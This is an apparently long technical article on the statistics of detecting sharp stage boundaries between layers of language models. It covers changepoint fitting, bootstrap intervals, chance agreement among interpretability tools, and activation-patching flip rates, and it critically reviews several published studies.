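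The estimate of φ depends on whether the researcher assumes a boundary exists. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) reports three estimates of φ for the ratio of annual rainfall in two Massachusetts cities. A standard estimator that ignores changepoints gives 0.547. Given three changepoint dates, the same estimator gives 0.273, because the shifts now account for some of what had looked like dependence. A method designed to resist changepoints gives −0.268. With layers, removing a fitted step before estimating φ makes the layers look more independent than they are and the step more significant. Leaving a real step in has the opposite effect.

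Some dependence lasts much longer than an AR(1) model allows. *The S-Estimator in Change-Point Random Model with Long Memory* (2009) cites a finding by Kuan and Hsu that least squares can indicate a changepoint in long-memory data that have none. A residual stream plausibly has long memory, since each layer adds to it rather than replacing it.

A simulation can account for both the search and the dependence. The researcher first fits the best smooth curve to the real data. If this is a logistic curve, w needs a lower limit, such as w = 1, or the fitted curve will be nearly a step. The researcher then measures the size of the deviations from the curve and their φ, and generates a thousand artificial curves by adding new deviations with the same size and φ to the smooth curve. The researcher runs the whole search on each artificial curve and records how much better the best step fits than the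 best smooth curve. The boundary has support if few of the thousand improvements are as large as the one in the real data. With 32 layers, φ can be estimated only to within about ±0.3, so the simulation should be repeated with several values of φ.

*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) builds the dependence into the changepoint method. Its model, DeCAFS, treats the data as a slowly wandering level plus AR(1) noise plus occasional jumps. Once the dependence is modelled, positive correlation can make jumps easier to detect, because neighbouring values share most of their noise and a sudden difference between them stands out. The paper proves that DeCAFS finds the correct number of changepoints as the series becomes infinitely long, which is of limited use for a network with 32 layers.

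### Bootstrap intervals over prompts

All of these methods work on one averaged curve, and a different set of prompts would give a slightly different curve. The bootstrap estimates how much the fitted boundary would vary as a result. The researcher draws N prompts at random from the original N, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then averages their curves, fits the boundary again and records the layer. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded layers forms the bootstrap interval.

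Each draw has to take a prompt's whole curve to preserve the dependence between layers. Each repetition should also redo every step that the data influenced, such as smoothing, selecting peaks or training probes. If copies of a prompt land in both the training and test sets, the probe's accuracy will look too high. Splitting the prompts before resampling prevents this.

Prompts that share a template are not independent. Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 prompts made from 20 templates, such as "The capital of X is", with 50 prompts each. If two prompts from the same template have boundary depths that correlate at 0.5, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative is

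1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 39

Resampling individual prompts would give an interval about five times too narrow. The researcher should instead draw 20 templates with replacement and include all the prompts from each. The interval is still rough with so few templates, and adding templates helps far more than adding prompts to existing ones. Neither kind of resampling captures variation between training seeds, which can only be measured with separately trained models.

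A bootstrap interval can be narrow even when there is no sharp boundary. For example, 1,000 prompts might each give a straight rise across 32 layers, plus independent noise at each layer with a standard deviation of 5% of the rise. Their average is almost perfectly straight, but the best-fitting step falls after layer 16 in nearly every resample, so the interval runs from 16 to 16. The interval correctly reflects how stable the estimate is, even though a step is the wrong model for these data.

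### Location and width

The same problem arises when each prompt does have a sharp transition. Suppose that every prompt switches within a single layer but the depth of the switch varies, with a standard deviation of 3 layers. The standard error of the mean depth over 1,000 prompts is

3 / √1,000 ≈ 0.095 layers

and the 95% interval extends about 0.2 layers either way. A paper could truthfully report a boundary at layer 17.0 ± 0.2. Yet if the depths follow a bell curve, only 13% of the prompts switch within half a layer of that mean, and the middle 80% of them are spread over 7.7 layers. An engineer who removed a component after layer 17 would do so before the switch on nearly half of the prompts.

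A study therefore has to report the interval for the mean location, the spread of locations across prompts and the transition width on individual prompts as separate results. The spread needs one correction. A boundary fitted to a single prompt has its own error, which adds to the real variation:

(observed spread)² = (real spread)² + (fitting error)²

If the observed standard deviation is 3 layers and the fitting error is 2, the real spread is √5, or about 2.2 layers. Researchers can estimate the fitting error by simulating curves with a known boundary and the same amount of noise.

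### Eight Llama and Qwen models

Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, claim that language models spontaneously develop discrete boundaries. They studied eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, four of Meta's Llama models and four of Alibaba's Qwen models. In their theory, two boundaries divide each model into three stages: local processing of words, intermediate processing of syntax and meaning, and global processing of longer passages. They call their argument for exactly two boundaries heuristic and say they added the three labels afterwards as descriptions.

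The theory defines a boundary as a depth where there is a jump in the rate at which the network compresses information about its input. Nobody can measure that rate directly in a large model, so Zhang and colleagues used a weighted sum of three substitutes, computed on 3,631 paragraphs of Wikipedia text. The substitutes were one minus the CKA between adjacent layers (weight 1.0), the relative change in the average score of seven linguistic probes (0.8), and the difference between the attention patterns of adjacent layers (0.6). They counted a peak in the combined curve as a boundary if it rose more than 0.3 above its surroundings and was at least three layers from the next peak.

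Every model produced two such peaks, which the paper treats as confirmation, but peaks in a curve of layer-to-layer change are weak evidence because even a steady process gives an uneven curve when measured layer by layer. The paper's bootstrap, with 1,000 resamples, measures how precisely the data locate the peaks. For comparison, the last column of the table gives calculated 95% ranges for the earlier and the later of two layers picked at random, at least three apart and excluding the first and last layers.

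| Model | Layers | First boundary (95% interval) | Second boundary (95% interval) | Ranges for two random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 10 (2–24) | 23 (8–30) | 1–24, 7–30 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 15 (3–29) | 28 (11–37) | 1–30, 9–38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 13 (2–24) | 26 (9–30) | 1–24, 7–30 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80 | 28 (3–62) | 55 (16–76) | 1–64, 15–78 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 32 | 2 (3–23) | 12 (9–30) | 1–24, 7–30 |
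| Qwen1.5-14B | 40 | 2 (2–2) | 9 (6–8) | 1–30, 9–38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 7 (2–21) | 24 (9–26) | 1–20, 7–26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 4 (3–36) | 28 (12–45) | 1–37, 10–46 |

The intervals are 22 layers wide at both boundaries of Llama-2-7B, and 59 and 60 layers wide in Llama-3-70B. Only Qwen1.5-14B has narrow intervals. In five of the eight models, the interval for the first boundary contains the estimate for the second.

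Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to physically diffuse transitions, and call Qwen1.5-14B's transition the sharpest in the study. This confuses uncertainty about a transition's location with the transition's width. A bootstrap interval measures how far the estimate moves between resamples, and a very diffuse change can have a perfectly stable estimate, as the straight-line example shows. A broad, flat peak could make the estimate unstable, but a simpler explanation is that the combined curve has many peaks of similar height. Small changes in the data would then change which peak is highest, and the estimate would jump between distant layers.

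The intervals fit this second explanation much better. In all seven unstable models, they come within three layers of the ranges expected from random placement. The two intervals also have nearly equal widths. In three models, they are exact mirror images about the middle of the network (in Llama-2-7B, reflecting 2–24 gives 8–30), and in the other four the reflection is off by at most two layers. Intervals for the earlier and later of two randomly placed layers mirror each other automatically, but intervals for two diffuse transitions of different kinds would do so only by coincidence.

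A histogram of the resampled positions would help distinguish the two explanations, since switching between peaks would produce several separate clusters and one broad transition would produce a single hump. The paper doesn't include this histogram or specify whether the resampled units were paragraphs. The unit matters because averages over 3,631 paragraphs should vary little between resamples. Even one broad transition would be a problem for the theory, because if it took up 59 of Llama-3-70B's 80 layers, little room would be left for three stages.

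The paper's appendix shows two estimates that lie outside their own intervals: the first boundary of Qwen1.5-7B and the second boundary of Qwen1.5-14B, the one model that had seemed stable. It also shows that the combined curve can put the first boundary where none of the three signals puts it. In Llama-3-70B, the signals place the first boundary at layers 3, 3 and 4, but the combined estimate is layer 28, which is where the attention signal places the second boundary. Across the eight models, the three signals disagree by an average of 6 layers about the first boundary and 16 about the second. The paper reports that CKA agrees with the combined first boundary in six models, but the positions match exactly in only three, and counting all six as agreement requires a tolerance of seven layers.

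The resamples do agree for Qwen1.5-14B. All three signals put its second boundary between layers 9 and 11, so something in its early layers evidently changes at a reproducible depth. But the paper reports no transition width for it, and the first boundary, at layer 2, leaves a local stage only one layer long. Zhang and colleagues also averaged each layer's activations over all token positions, so a massive activation at a single token could also produce a stable CKA peak.

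The paper's other main claim is that the model family determines where the boundaries lie. The paper measures variation with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Family | Mean first boundary (relative depth) | Coefficient of variation | Mean second boundary (relative depth) | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 36.1% | 0.095 | 73.0% | 0.067 |
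| Qwen | 11.1% | 0.726 | 51.0% | 0.465 |

The best evidence in the paper is that the first boundaries in the four Llama models all fall between 31% and 41% of depth. Four randomly placed boundaries would lie that close together only about 1% of the time. However, the combined first boundary coincides with the attention peak in Llama-2-7B but with the probe peak in Llama-2-13B, so it is doubtful that the same event happens at the same relative depth in both.

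The second boundary varies more among the Qwen models (a standard deviation of 24 percentage points of depth) than across all eight models (20 points). The paper counts this as a success too, because its theory predicts stable boundaries in families where architecture dominates and unstable ones elsewhere. But it sorts the families using the same boundaries that it then explains. The study also can't rule out an effect of model size. It found a correlation of only 0.17 between size and the first boundary, but by its own calculation, a sample of eight models would detect a true correlation of 0.5 just 27% of the time.

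Zhang and colleagues also tested the three segments by adding random noise to every layer of one segment, letting the model generate text, and measuring how far properties such as grammar errors and sentence-length variation moved from normal. Noise in the first segment of Llama-2-13B raised grammar errors from 0.33 to 13.18 per text. The first segment's sensitivity, averaged over the measures and divided by the number of layers, ranged from 0.003 in Qwen2.5-14B to 1.479 in Llama-2-13B, a ratio of 493. They attribute this ratio to the difference between model families.

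That figure compares the two most extreme of eight models. The ratio is already 16 within the Llama family and 46 within Qwen, and the first segment of Qwen2.5-7B is more sensitive than that of Llama-3-70B. The segments also differ in length, with 14 layers in one extreme case and 3 in the other. The paper's formula implies that the same amount of noise does more damage where activations are small, so differences in activation size could explain part of the ratio. Another prediction, that noise in the middle segment would do the most damage, held in three of the eight models.

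If early and late layers respond differently to noise, differences in sensitivity would appear wherever the boundaries were placed. As a control, Zhang and colleagues repeated the noise test with randomly placed boundaries, 20 times per model, and compared the total effect. In three models, the detected boundaries gave a weaker effect than the random ones did on average. They report p = 1.00 for all eight models, attribute this to the small number of trials, and recommend at least 50.

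More trials would not help much, because they would measure the spread of the random results more precisely without moving the detected boundaries further out within it. The strongest result is Qwen1.5-14B, at 1.68 standard deviations above the random average. If the random results follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05 with any number of trials, and one such result among eight models is unremarkable. Pooling all eight models gives a p-value of about 0.10. The reported p-values of 1.00 are also hard to reconcile with the reported averages. In five models, the detected boundaries beat the random average, so at least one random trial must have scored lower than they did, and a one-sided p-value must be below 1. The control provides no good evidence that the detected boundaries are better places to divide the network than random ones.

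### A stable location without a sharp change

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) obtained far more stable results in *HalluSAE* with a different measurement. They looked for the layers where a model's false answers diverge from its true ones, using 900 of each from Google's 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. They passed each layer's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then computed each answer's squared distance from the average true answer, which they call its potential energy, and measured the gap in energy between false and true answers.

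The transition zone starts at the first layer where the gap grows for three layers in a row, and ends where the gap is largest. This rule gave layers 23 to 35. In 1,000 bootstrap resamples, each of those 13 layers fell inside the zone at least 998 times. The estimated start was 23.0 ± 0.1. Changing the rule's settings made little difference, since 30 of 42 versions returned the same zone.

The end was less certain, at 36.3 ± 1.9, apparently because the estimate switched between two nearly equal maxima, at layers 35 and 39. Layers 36 to 39 joined the zone in 319 resamples. If the zone ended at layer 39 in those resamples and at layer 35 in the other 681, that would reproduce the reported mean, standard deviation and overlap between zones. The switching here was small and harmless, but similar switching probably occurred across whole networks in the Llama and Qwen study.

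Chen and colleagues describe the change as an abrupt phase transition, but the change is gradual, even though its location is estimated precisely. The gap rises from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35, a factor of 20.7 over twelve steps, which steady growth of 29% per layer would produce. At that rate, the gap would take about seven layers to go from 10% to 90% of its rise, several times the one-layer standard. A curve that grows by a constant percentage also has no natural starting point. The rule picked layer 23 because the gap did not grow at layer 22, and a dip of any size would have had the same effect if it appeared in nearly every resample.

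The detection results also suggest differences of degree. A classifier that used features from layers 23 to 35 separated false answers from true ones with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last 13 layers gave 0.88, the first 13 gave 0.81, and 13 layers chosen at random gave 0.83. Features from the zone are useful for detecting false answers, but the layers outside it carry much of the same information.

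Part of the growth may come from the activations getting larger. Squared distance grows with the square of the vectors' length, so if all activations lengthened by 13% per layer without changing direction, the gap would grow by about 29% per layer. Dividing the gap at each layer by the average squared length there would show how much of the transition remains after correcting for size.

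## When does agreement among tools count as evidence?

Agreement among tools is evidence of a boundary only to the extent that the tools can err independently. Two tools that use the same distorted activations can show the same false boundary, and a third tool that uses them adds little evidence. Before counting agreement as evidence, we need to know what the tools have in common and how often they would agree if there were no boundary.

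### What the tools have in common

The table ranks four pairs of tools, starting with the pair that has the most in common.

| Pair of tools | What both depend on | Error that agreement makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens and tuned lens | Prompts, activations, output matrix, softmax | A late change of coordinates |
| Probe and CKA | Prompts, activations | A quirk of the probe's labels or of CKA's weighting |
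| Probe and layer deletion | Prompts | Reading information that the model does not use |
| Probe and analysis of weights | Only the model itself | A quirk of the chosen prompts |

The tuned lens differs from the logit lens only in its trained correction for each layer. If a token's probability jumps at layer 20 under both lenses, a late change of coordinates is an unlikely explanation. But both lenses apply the softmax, so a steady rise in log-odds would produce the jump in both.

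Disagreement between such similar tools is more informative than agreement, because only the tuned lens's correction can explain it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports a large disagreement. Under the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia. Under the logit lens, these tokens were a minority of the top predictions in early layers, and most top predictions came from outside the thousand most frequent tokens.

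Neither a probe nor CKA uses the output matrix. A probe can rely on a low-variance direction that barely affects CKA, but a massive activation can affect both.

An intervention such as deleting a layer measures the model's behavior, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets an intermediate state. But interventions usually use the same prompts as the other tools, and any score based on probabilities or flipped answers can show a threshold effect.

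### Reading a layer's work from its weights

An analysis of weights alone needs no prompts or activations. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) analyzed the weights of the first attention sublayer in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. They were looking for detokenization, which means reassembling words that the tokenizer has split, such as "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens".

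Each attention head scores every earlier token, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. In GPT-2, the input to the first layer at position i is

x(i) = (e(i) + p(i)) / σ(i)

where e(i) is the embedding of the token, p(i) is the embedding of its position, and σ(i) is the standard deviation of the entries in their sum. Kamoda and colleagues combined each head's weights into one matrix W and one vector b, so that the score from token i to an earlier token j is

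score(i, j) = x(i) W x(j)ᵀ + b x(j)ᵀ

Substituting the embeddings splits this score into six terms. One compares the two tokens, one compares the two positions, and two compare a token with a position. Of the remaining two, one depends only on the earlier token and the other only on its position.

The term that compares tokens shows whether a head links the parts of split words. For each second token, Kamoda and colleagues computed the term against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and checked whether it was high for tokens that often come just before the second token in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88 on average, while four of the twelve heads scored below 0.5. Given "iens", head 7 ranked "sap" first and "Al" second, forming "sapiens" and "Aliens".

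The position terms favour nearby tokens regardless of the text. Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with the model's attention on real text. Head 7 behaved much as predicted, but head 1 did not, and they attribute this to head 1's strong preference for tokens identical to the current one.

Lad and colleagues also found, by running models on text, that attention in early layers favours nearby tokens. A quirk of their text sample could not have produced the same pattern in the weights, so this agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two probes.

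However, it supports a claim about what the first layer does, but not about where that work ends. The method doesn't extend easily to the second layer, because that layer's input includes the first layer's output, which depends on the text. The method also relies on learned position embeddings and on bias terms, and Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lack these bias terms. Even in GPT-2's first layer, Kamoda and colleagues could not yet explain how the model avoids joining tokens that are already whole words.

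### How often tools agree by chance

A 32-layer model has 31 gaps between neighbouring layers. If two tools each place one boundary at random among them, there are 31 × 31 = 961 equally likely outcomes. The tools choose the same gap in 31 of these, neighbouring gaps in 60, and gaps two apart in 58. They therefore fall within two layers of each other with probability

(31 + 60 + 58) / 961 = 15.5%

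The table gives this probability for other tolerances. The last column assumes that both tools choose at random among only the middle 11 gaps.

| Largest distance that counts as agreement | Any of 31 gaps | Middle 11 gaps only |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| 1 layer | 9.5% | 25.6% |
| 2 layers | 15.5% | 40.5% |
| 3 layers | 21.3% | 53.7% |
| 5 layers | 32.4% | 75.2% |
| 7 layers | 42.6% | 90.1% |

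The last column is often more realistic, because fitting a step by least squares pulls the estimated boundary towards the middle. Two tools that each measured a straight rise would agree perfectly, even though neither curve has a boundary. Simulating smooth curves with realistic noise for each tool, and counting how often the fitted boundaries coincide, gives a better estimate of chance agreement.

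Chance agreement is also more likely when a tool reports several boundaries. If one tool reports two random boundaries and another reports one, there is a 29% chance that at least one of the first tool's boundaries lies within two layers of the second's. Agreement among three tools is stronger evidence, because three random boundaries, one from each tool, all fall within a span of two layers only 1.9% of the time.

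A fixed tolerance ignores how precise the estimates are. If two estimates each have a standard error of half a layer, a difference of two layers is 2.8 standard errors and suggests that the tools are locating different things. If both intervals cover most of the network, they will overlap almost regardless of where the boundaries are. Researchers should report the difference between the estimates with its own interval.

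### Estimating each boundary before combining

These comparisons require a separate estimate from each tool. Adding the tools' curves before comparing them can hide a disagreement. For example, suppose one tool gives a bell-shaped hump centred on layer 12 and another gives an equal hump centred on layer 18, each with a standard deviation of 4 layers. Their sum is a single hump that peaks at layer 15, where neither tool found a boundary. The fused signals of Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem in Llama-3-70B.

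The estimates also have to refer to the same point on the curve. If a logistic change has w = 3, its 10% point comes 6.6 layers before its midpoint. Comparing the onset of one signal with the midpoint of another could therefore create a false disagreement or hide a real one. Researchers should choose the point in advance and search every layer with every tool, because looking for a probe's boundary only near the layer already identified with a lens would guarantee agreement.

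### Two ways to combine results

One rule is to accept a boundary only if every test finds it. Suppose each test detects 80% of real boundaries and gives a false alarm in 20% of models without one. If three such tests err independently, all three pass in 51% of models with a boundary and 0.8% of models without one. The rule misses nearly half of the real boundaries, but its false-alarm rate can't exceed the lowest rate among the individual tests, even if their errors are correlated.

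The other rule uses likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is with a boundary than without one, so a positive result from one of these tests has a ratio of 80/20, or 4 to 1. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratios gives the updated odds. If the odds of a boundary were 1 to 10 beforehand, three independent positive results give

(1/10) × 4 × 4 × 4 = 6.4

or odds of 6.4 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. If the three results are really copies of one result, only one factor of 4 applies. The odds are then 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%.

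Most real tools fall between these cases, so the ratio for each new result has to take the earlier results into account. Suppose that, in a model without a boundary, an artefact makes the second and third tests each falsely report one 60% of the time when the earlier tests have done so. In models with a boundary, each test still detects it 80% of the time. Their ratios drop from 4 to 80/60, or about 1.33, and the final odds are 0.71 to 1. Together, the two extra tools multiply the odds by about 1.78, less than half the factor of 4 that one independent tool would contribute.

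The same approach can measure how strongly agreement on location supports a real boundary. If two tools would place the boundary within two layers of each other 80% of the time when it is real, and 15.5% of the time when placing it at random, then such agreement is 5.2 times as likely with a real boundary. If both tools favour the middle 11 gaps, they agree by chance more often, and the ratio is only 2.0.

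Likelihood ratios can also account for a negative result. A negative result from one of the tests above has a ratio of 20/80, which cancels one positive result without ruling out the boundary. But the ratios are accurate only if the tests' error rates are, and nobody can learn those rates from a model whose boundaries are unknown.

A sharp boundary requires a concentrated change, a narrow transition and a change in the kind of processing. The tests for all three should pass, because strong evidence for one property can't make up for the absence of another. When several tools measure the same property, multiplying their likelihood ratios makes better use of the results than requiring every tool's test to pass.

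### Four stages and their signatures

Lad and colleagues gathered unusually varied evidence for stages. They studied 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most measurements used a million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection.

They first intervened on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, either deleting a single layer by setting its update to zero or swapping two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. The first layer falls outside that range, since deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was similarly damaging in some models, though GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that some neighbouring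 layers can work in either order.

Lad and colleagues also made CKA maps, which showed blocks of similar layers in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and other models. Based on these results, they proposed four stages and looked for signs of each.

In detokenization, the model combines nearby tokens into words and names. Attention in early layers concentrated on the few preceding tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moved information from the earlier parts of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last token.

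Lad and colleagues call the next stage feature engineering, in which the model builds features that describe meaning in context. They trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell, all within a range of roughly ten percentage points.

In prediction ensembling, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token. From about the middle of the network, logit-lens predictions steadily became less spread out (lower entropy) and closer to the final prediction (lower KL divergence). Prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, also appeared at about that depth. To test whether such neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from their activations whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons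 were more accurate than every single-neuron probe and sometimes more accurate than the model itself.

The last stage, residual sharpening, removes unlikely candidates. Suppression neurons, which lower the scores of particular tokens, were most common in the final layers, where the MLP updates were also largest.

| Signature | What it depends on | Where it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from deleting or swapping layers | Model output | After the first layer, and again near the end |
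| Attention to nearby tokens | Attention weights on text | Declines progressively with depth |
| Word-meaning probe | Activations | Peaks near the middle |
| Logit-lens entropy and KL divergence | Activations, output matrix | Fall steadily from about the middle |
| Prediction neurons | Weights, including the output matrix | Appear near the middle, peak at about 85% of depth |
| Suppression neurons | Weights, including the output matrix | Most common in the final layers |

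The signatures don't point to a single layer where detokenization ends. The intervention results would put the end right after the first layer. The attention curve declines with no obvious stopping point, and Lad and colleagues say that the heads that join up long words are more concentrated in the first half of the network. Depending on the signature, the stage could span one layer or half the network.

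Agreement is better for the change from feature engineering to prediction ensembling, which three signatures place near the middle of the network. But "near the middle" is loose: if it means 40–60% of depth, it covers about ten of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Three points placed uniformly at random along the network would all fall within a span of 20% of its depth about 10% of the time.

The signatures also mark different points on their curves. The word-meaning probe peaks near the middle of the model, where the other two signatures start to change. Neighbouring layers differ very little at the top of a smooth peak, and where an onset becomes visible depends partly on the size of the signal. The density of prediction neurons in Phi models, for example, is five to eight times that in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues plotted several of the signatures together after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, which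 makes their shapes easier to compare but hides these differences in size. They didn't estimate a changepoint for any signature.

The logit lens and the neuron counts are less independent than they seem, because both assume that a layer writes in the same coordinates the model's output matrix uses. Lad and colleagues classified each neuron by multiplying its output weights by that matrix and examining the resulting effects on tokens. This method uses no activations, but if earlier layers use different coordinates, it will miss neurons that promote tokens, and both signatures will appear only where the coordinates match. Researchers could test this by applying the tuned lens's correction to the activations and to each neuron's output weights.

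The swapping experiment provides more direct evidence of a change in processing, since it concerns the operation a layer performs as well as the information it contains. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared a moved layer's update with the one that the layer normally in that position would have made. In the first half of the network, the two were often similar, particularly for MLP sublayers. Around halfway, the similarity fell sharply, and layers became more specialised. But the experiment covers only two models, and the paper doesn't estimate the layer at which the transition occurs or how many layers it spans.

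Averaging over tokens is another difficulty, as Lad and colleagues acknowledge. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that final predictions that were determiners, such as "the", first ranked top in the tuned lens at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. An average curve that starts to fall near the middle could combine predictions that first rank top at many different depths.

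Lad and colleagues therefore provide much stronger evidence that layers at different depths do different work than that there are boundaries between stages. Their own caveat that the boundaries are approximate is consistent with this. An earlier version of the paper, covering 11 models, described a "phase transition" in the KL curve, while the later text describes the model as gradually committing to an output. The NeurIPS abstract, titled *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the account a hypothesis, whereas the earlier abstract called it a framework. It also renames the last stage "residual calibration", which better fits Pythia, whose predictions sometimes become less certain in the final layers.

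### A lens and a patching experiment

Gupta and colleagues compared a tuned lens with activation patching, which are more independent of each other than two lenses would be. They tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks with a fixed set of answers. The tasks included MMLU, an exam with answers A to D, and SST, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt contained four worked examples before the question.

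The tuned lens suggested two phases. The valid answers rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the network, and the later layers then reordered them. Gupta and colleagues defined the transition as the earliest layer at which the valid answers fill the top places. For MMLU, the top four tokens must be A, B, C and D, and for SST, the top two must be "positive" and "negative".

They then took the activation at the answer position in an SST prompt and patched it into an MMLU prompt at the same layer. In Pythia 6.9B, the model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. They plotted the share of each kind of answer against the patched layer and compared the crossover with the average transition layer from the lens.

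Gupta and colleagues say that the two match "very nicely", but the comparison is visual. They give no distance in layers, no interval for either estimate and no calculation of how often a match would occur by chance. They report that the lens predicted the crossover in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but not in Llama 3 8B.

The strength of three matches out of four as evidence depends on the tolerance and on where the tools tend to place boundaries. If a match means a distance of at most two layers, and all four models are treated as having 32 layers, random placement anywhere would produce at least three matches 1.3% of the time. Random placement within the middle 11 gaps would do so 18% of the time. MMLU and SST also have separate lens transitions, so counting a match with either one makes chance agreement more likely.

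The failure in Llama 3 8B shows how much the lens estimate depends on its definition. Around the transition, the top tokens for SST included "neutral", which was not one of the answers. For MMLU, three of the four answer letters reached the top four much earlier than the last one, and a lowercase letter sometimes took one of the four places. In one SST example, "positive" ranked first from about layer 19, but "negative" did not reach the top two until about layer 29. A looser definition might restore the match, but choosing it after seeing the patching curve would weaken the evidence.

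Gupta and colleagues describe the patching experiment as independent of the lens, and it does avoid the lens's trained correction. But both methods start from the residual stream at the answer position and test what the model will output from there. The lens is trained to predict the final output with a matrix and an offset, while patching uses the model's remaining layers to produce an answer in the new prompt. Agreement therefore shows that the lens predicts the model's behaviour well. It is weaker evidence that the boundary is sharp, because both results depend on thresholds, one for which tokens reach the top ranks and the other for which answer the model ranks first.

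Comparing the two methods on individual pairs of prompts would be a stronger test. For each pair, a researcher could record the depth of the lens transition on the SST prompt and the earliest layer at which patching produces a sentiment word. With 200 unrelated pairs, chance correlations between the two depths would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a correlation of 0.3 would be hard to dismiss as chance. A shared tendency to place boundaries mid-network could make the averages agree, but it would not make the two depths correlate across pairs.

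## What does an abrupt change in a patching curve show?

An abrupt change in a patching curve shows that attention has moved the information an answer depends on from one token position to another by a certain depth. This is weak evidence of a boundary between stages, because most patching experiments are designed so that the curve must rise or fall somewhere in the network. Only the location and width of the change depend on how the model works.

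### Patching at every layer

A patching experiment needs two prompts of equal length that differ in a few tokens. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) used pairs in which both prompts list two facts, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange". The base prompt then asks for the glyph, and the source prompt asks for the fruit.

The experimenter saves the residual stream from the source run, then runs the base prompt and swaps in the saved vectors at a chosen set of positions M after l layers. If the model now answers "orange" instead of "sigma", the answer has flipped. Over N pairs of prompts,

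FlipRate(l, M) = (1/N) × (number of pairs whose top answer after patching is the source answer)

Here l = 0 means the embeddings before the first layer, and l = L means the residual stream after the last of the L layers.

The flip rate registers only which answer ranks first. Recovery is a continuous measure of the same effect. Let D be the logit of the source answer minus the logit of the base answer. Then

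recovery(l) = (D after patching − D in the base run) / (D in the source run − D in the base run)

A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a recovery of 1 means the patched model favours the source answer as strongly as the unpatched model does on the source prompt.

### Why the curve has to change somewhere

Suppose M contains every token that differs between the prompts but not the final token, which is the same in both. Before the first layer, the residual stream holds only embeddings. Replacing the embeddings that differ turns the base prompt into the source prompt, so the model has to give the source answer. After the last layer, the model computes the next token from the final position alone, so patching M can't affect the answer. The flip rate therefore has to fall from 100% to 0%.

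Patching only the final position has the opposite effect. The two prompts have the same embedding there, so a patch before the first layer changes nothing. After the last layer, the patch supplies the only vector that the output matrix uses, so the model must give the source answer.

The table gives the two ends of the curve for several designs, assuming that the model answers both unpatched prompts correctly.

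| Patched position | Flip rate before the first layer | Flip rate after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Every token that differs (final token shared) | 100% | 0% |
| Final token, if shared | 0% | 100% |
| Final token, if it is the only one that differs | 100% | 100% |
| A shared token before the first difference | 0% | 0% |
| A shared token after the first difference but before the final token | 0% | 0% |

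If the model answers only 90% of the source prompts correctly, the 100% entries become 90%. Patching each layer's input instead of its output stops one layer short of the right-hand column.

A curve that falls from 100% to 0% over 32 layers must drop by about 3 points per layer on average, however the model works. On a single prompt, the top answers at the two ends of the curve are fixed and different, so the answer must switch between two adjacent layers at least once, even if the processing is gradual. The same constraint applies to the crossover from answer letters to sentiment words that Gupta and colleagues found, because they patched the answer position, where a late patch has to produce the source answer.

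Patching a shared token that comes after the first difference is more informative. Its curve starts and ends at zero, so the design doesn't guarantee a rise in between. If the curve does rise, the token must have held information about the difference at those depths.

### A gradual transfer can flip the answer in one layer

A fall in the curve for the differing tokens means that attention has already copied what the answer requires to other positions. This copying can be gradual even when the flip rate changes abruptly. Suppose each of layers 11 to 20 copies an equal portion of the information from the instruction to the final token, and D is −5 in the base run and +5 in the source run. Patching the instruction after layer 10 makes all ten portions come from the source, which gives D = +5. Patching one layer later leaves one base portion in place and gives D = +4. D reaches 0 when the patch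 is after layer 15 and is negative after layer 16, where the model gives the base answer. Recovery falls by 10 points per layer, with a transition width of 8 layers, but the flip rate goes from 100% to 0% around layer 15.

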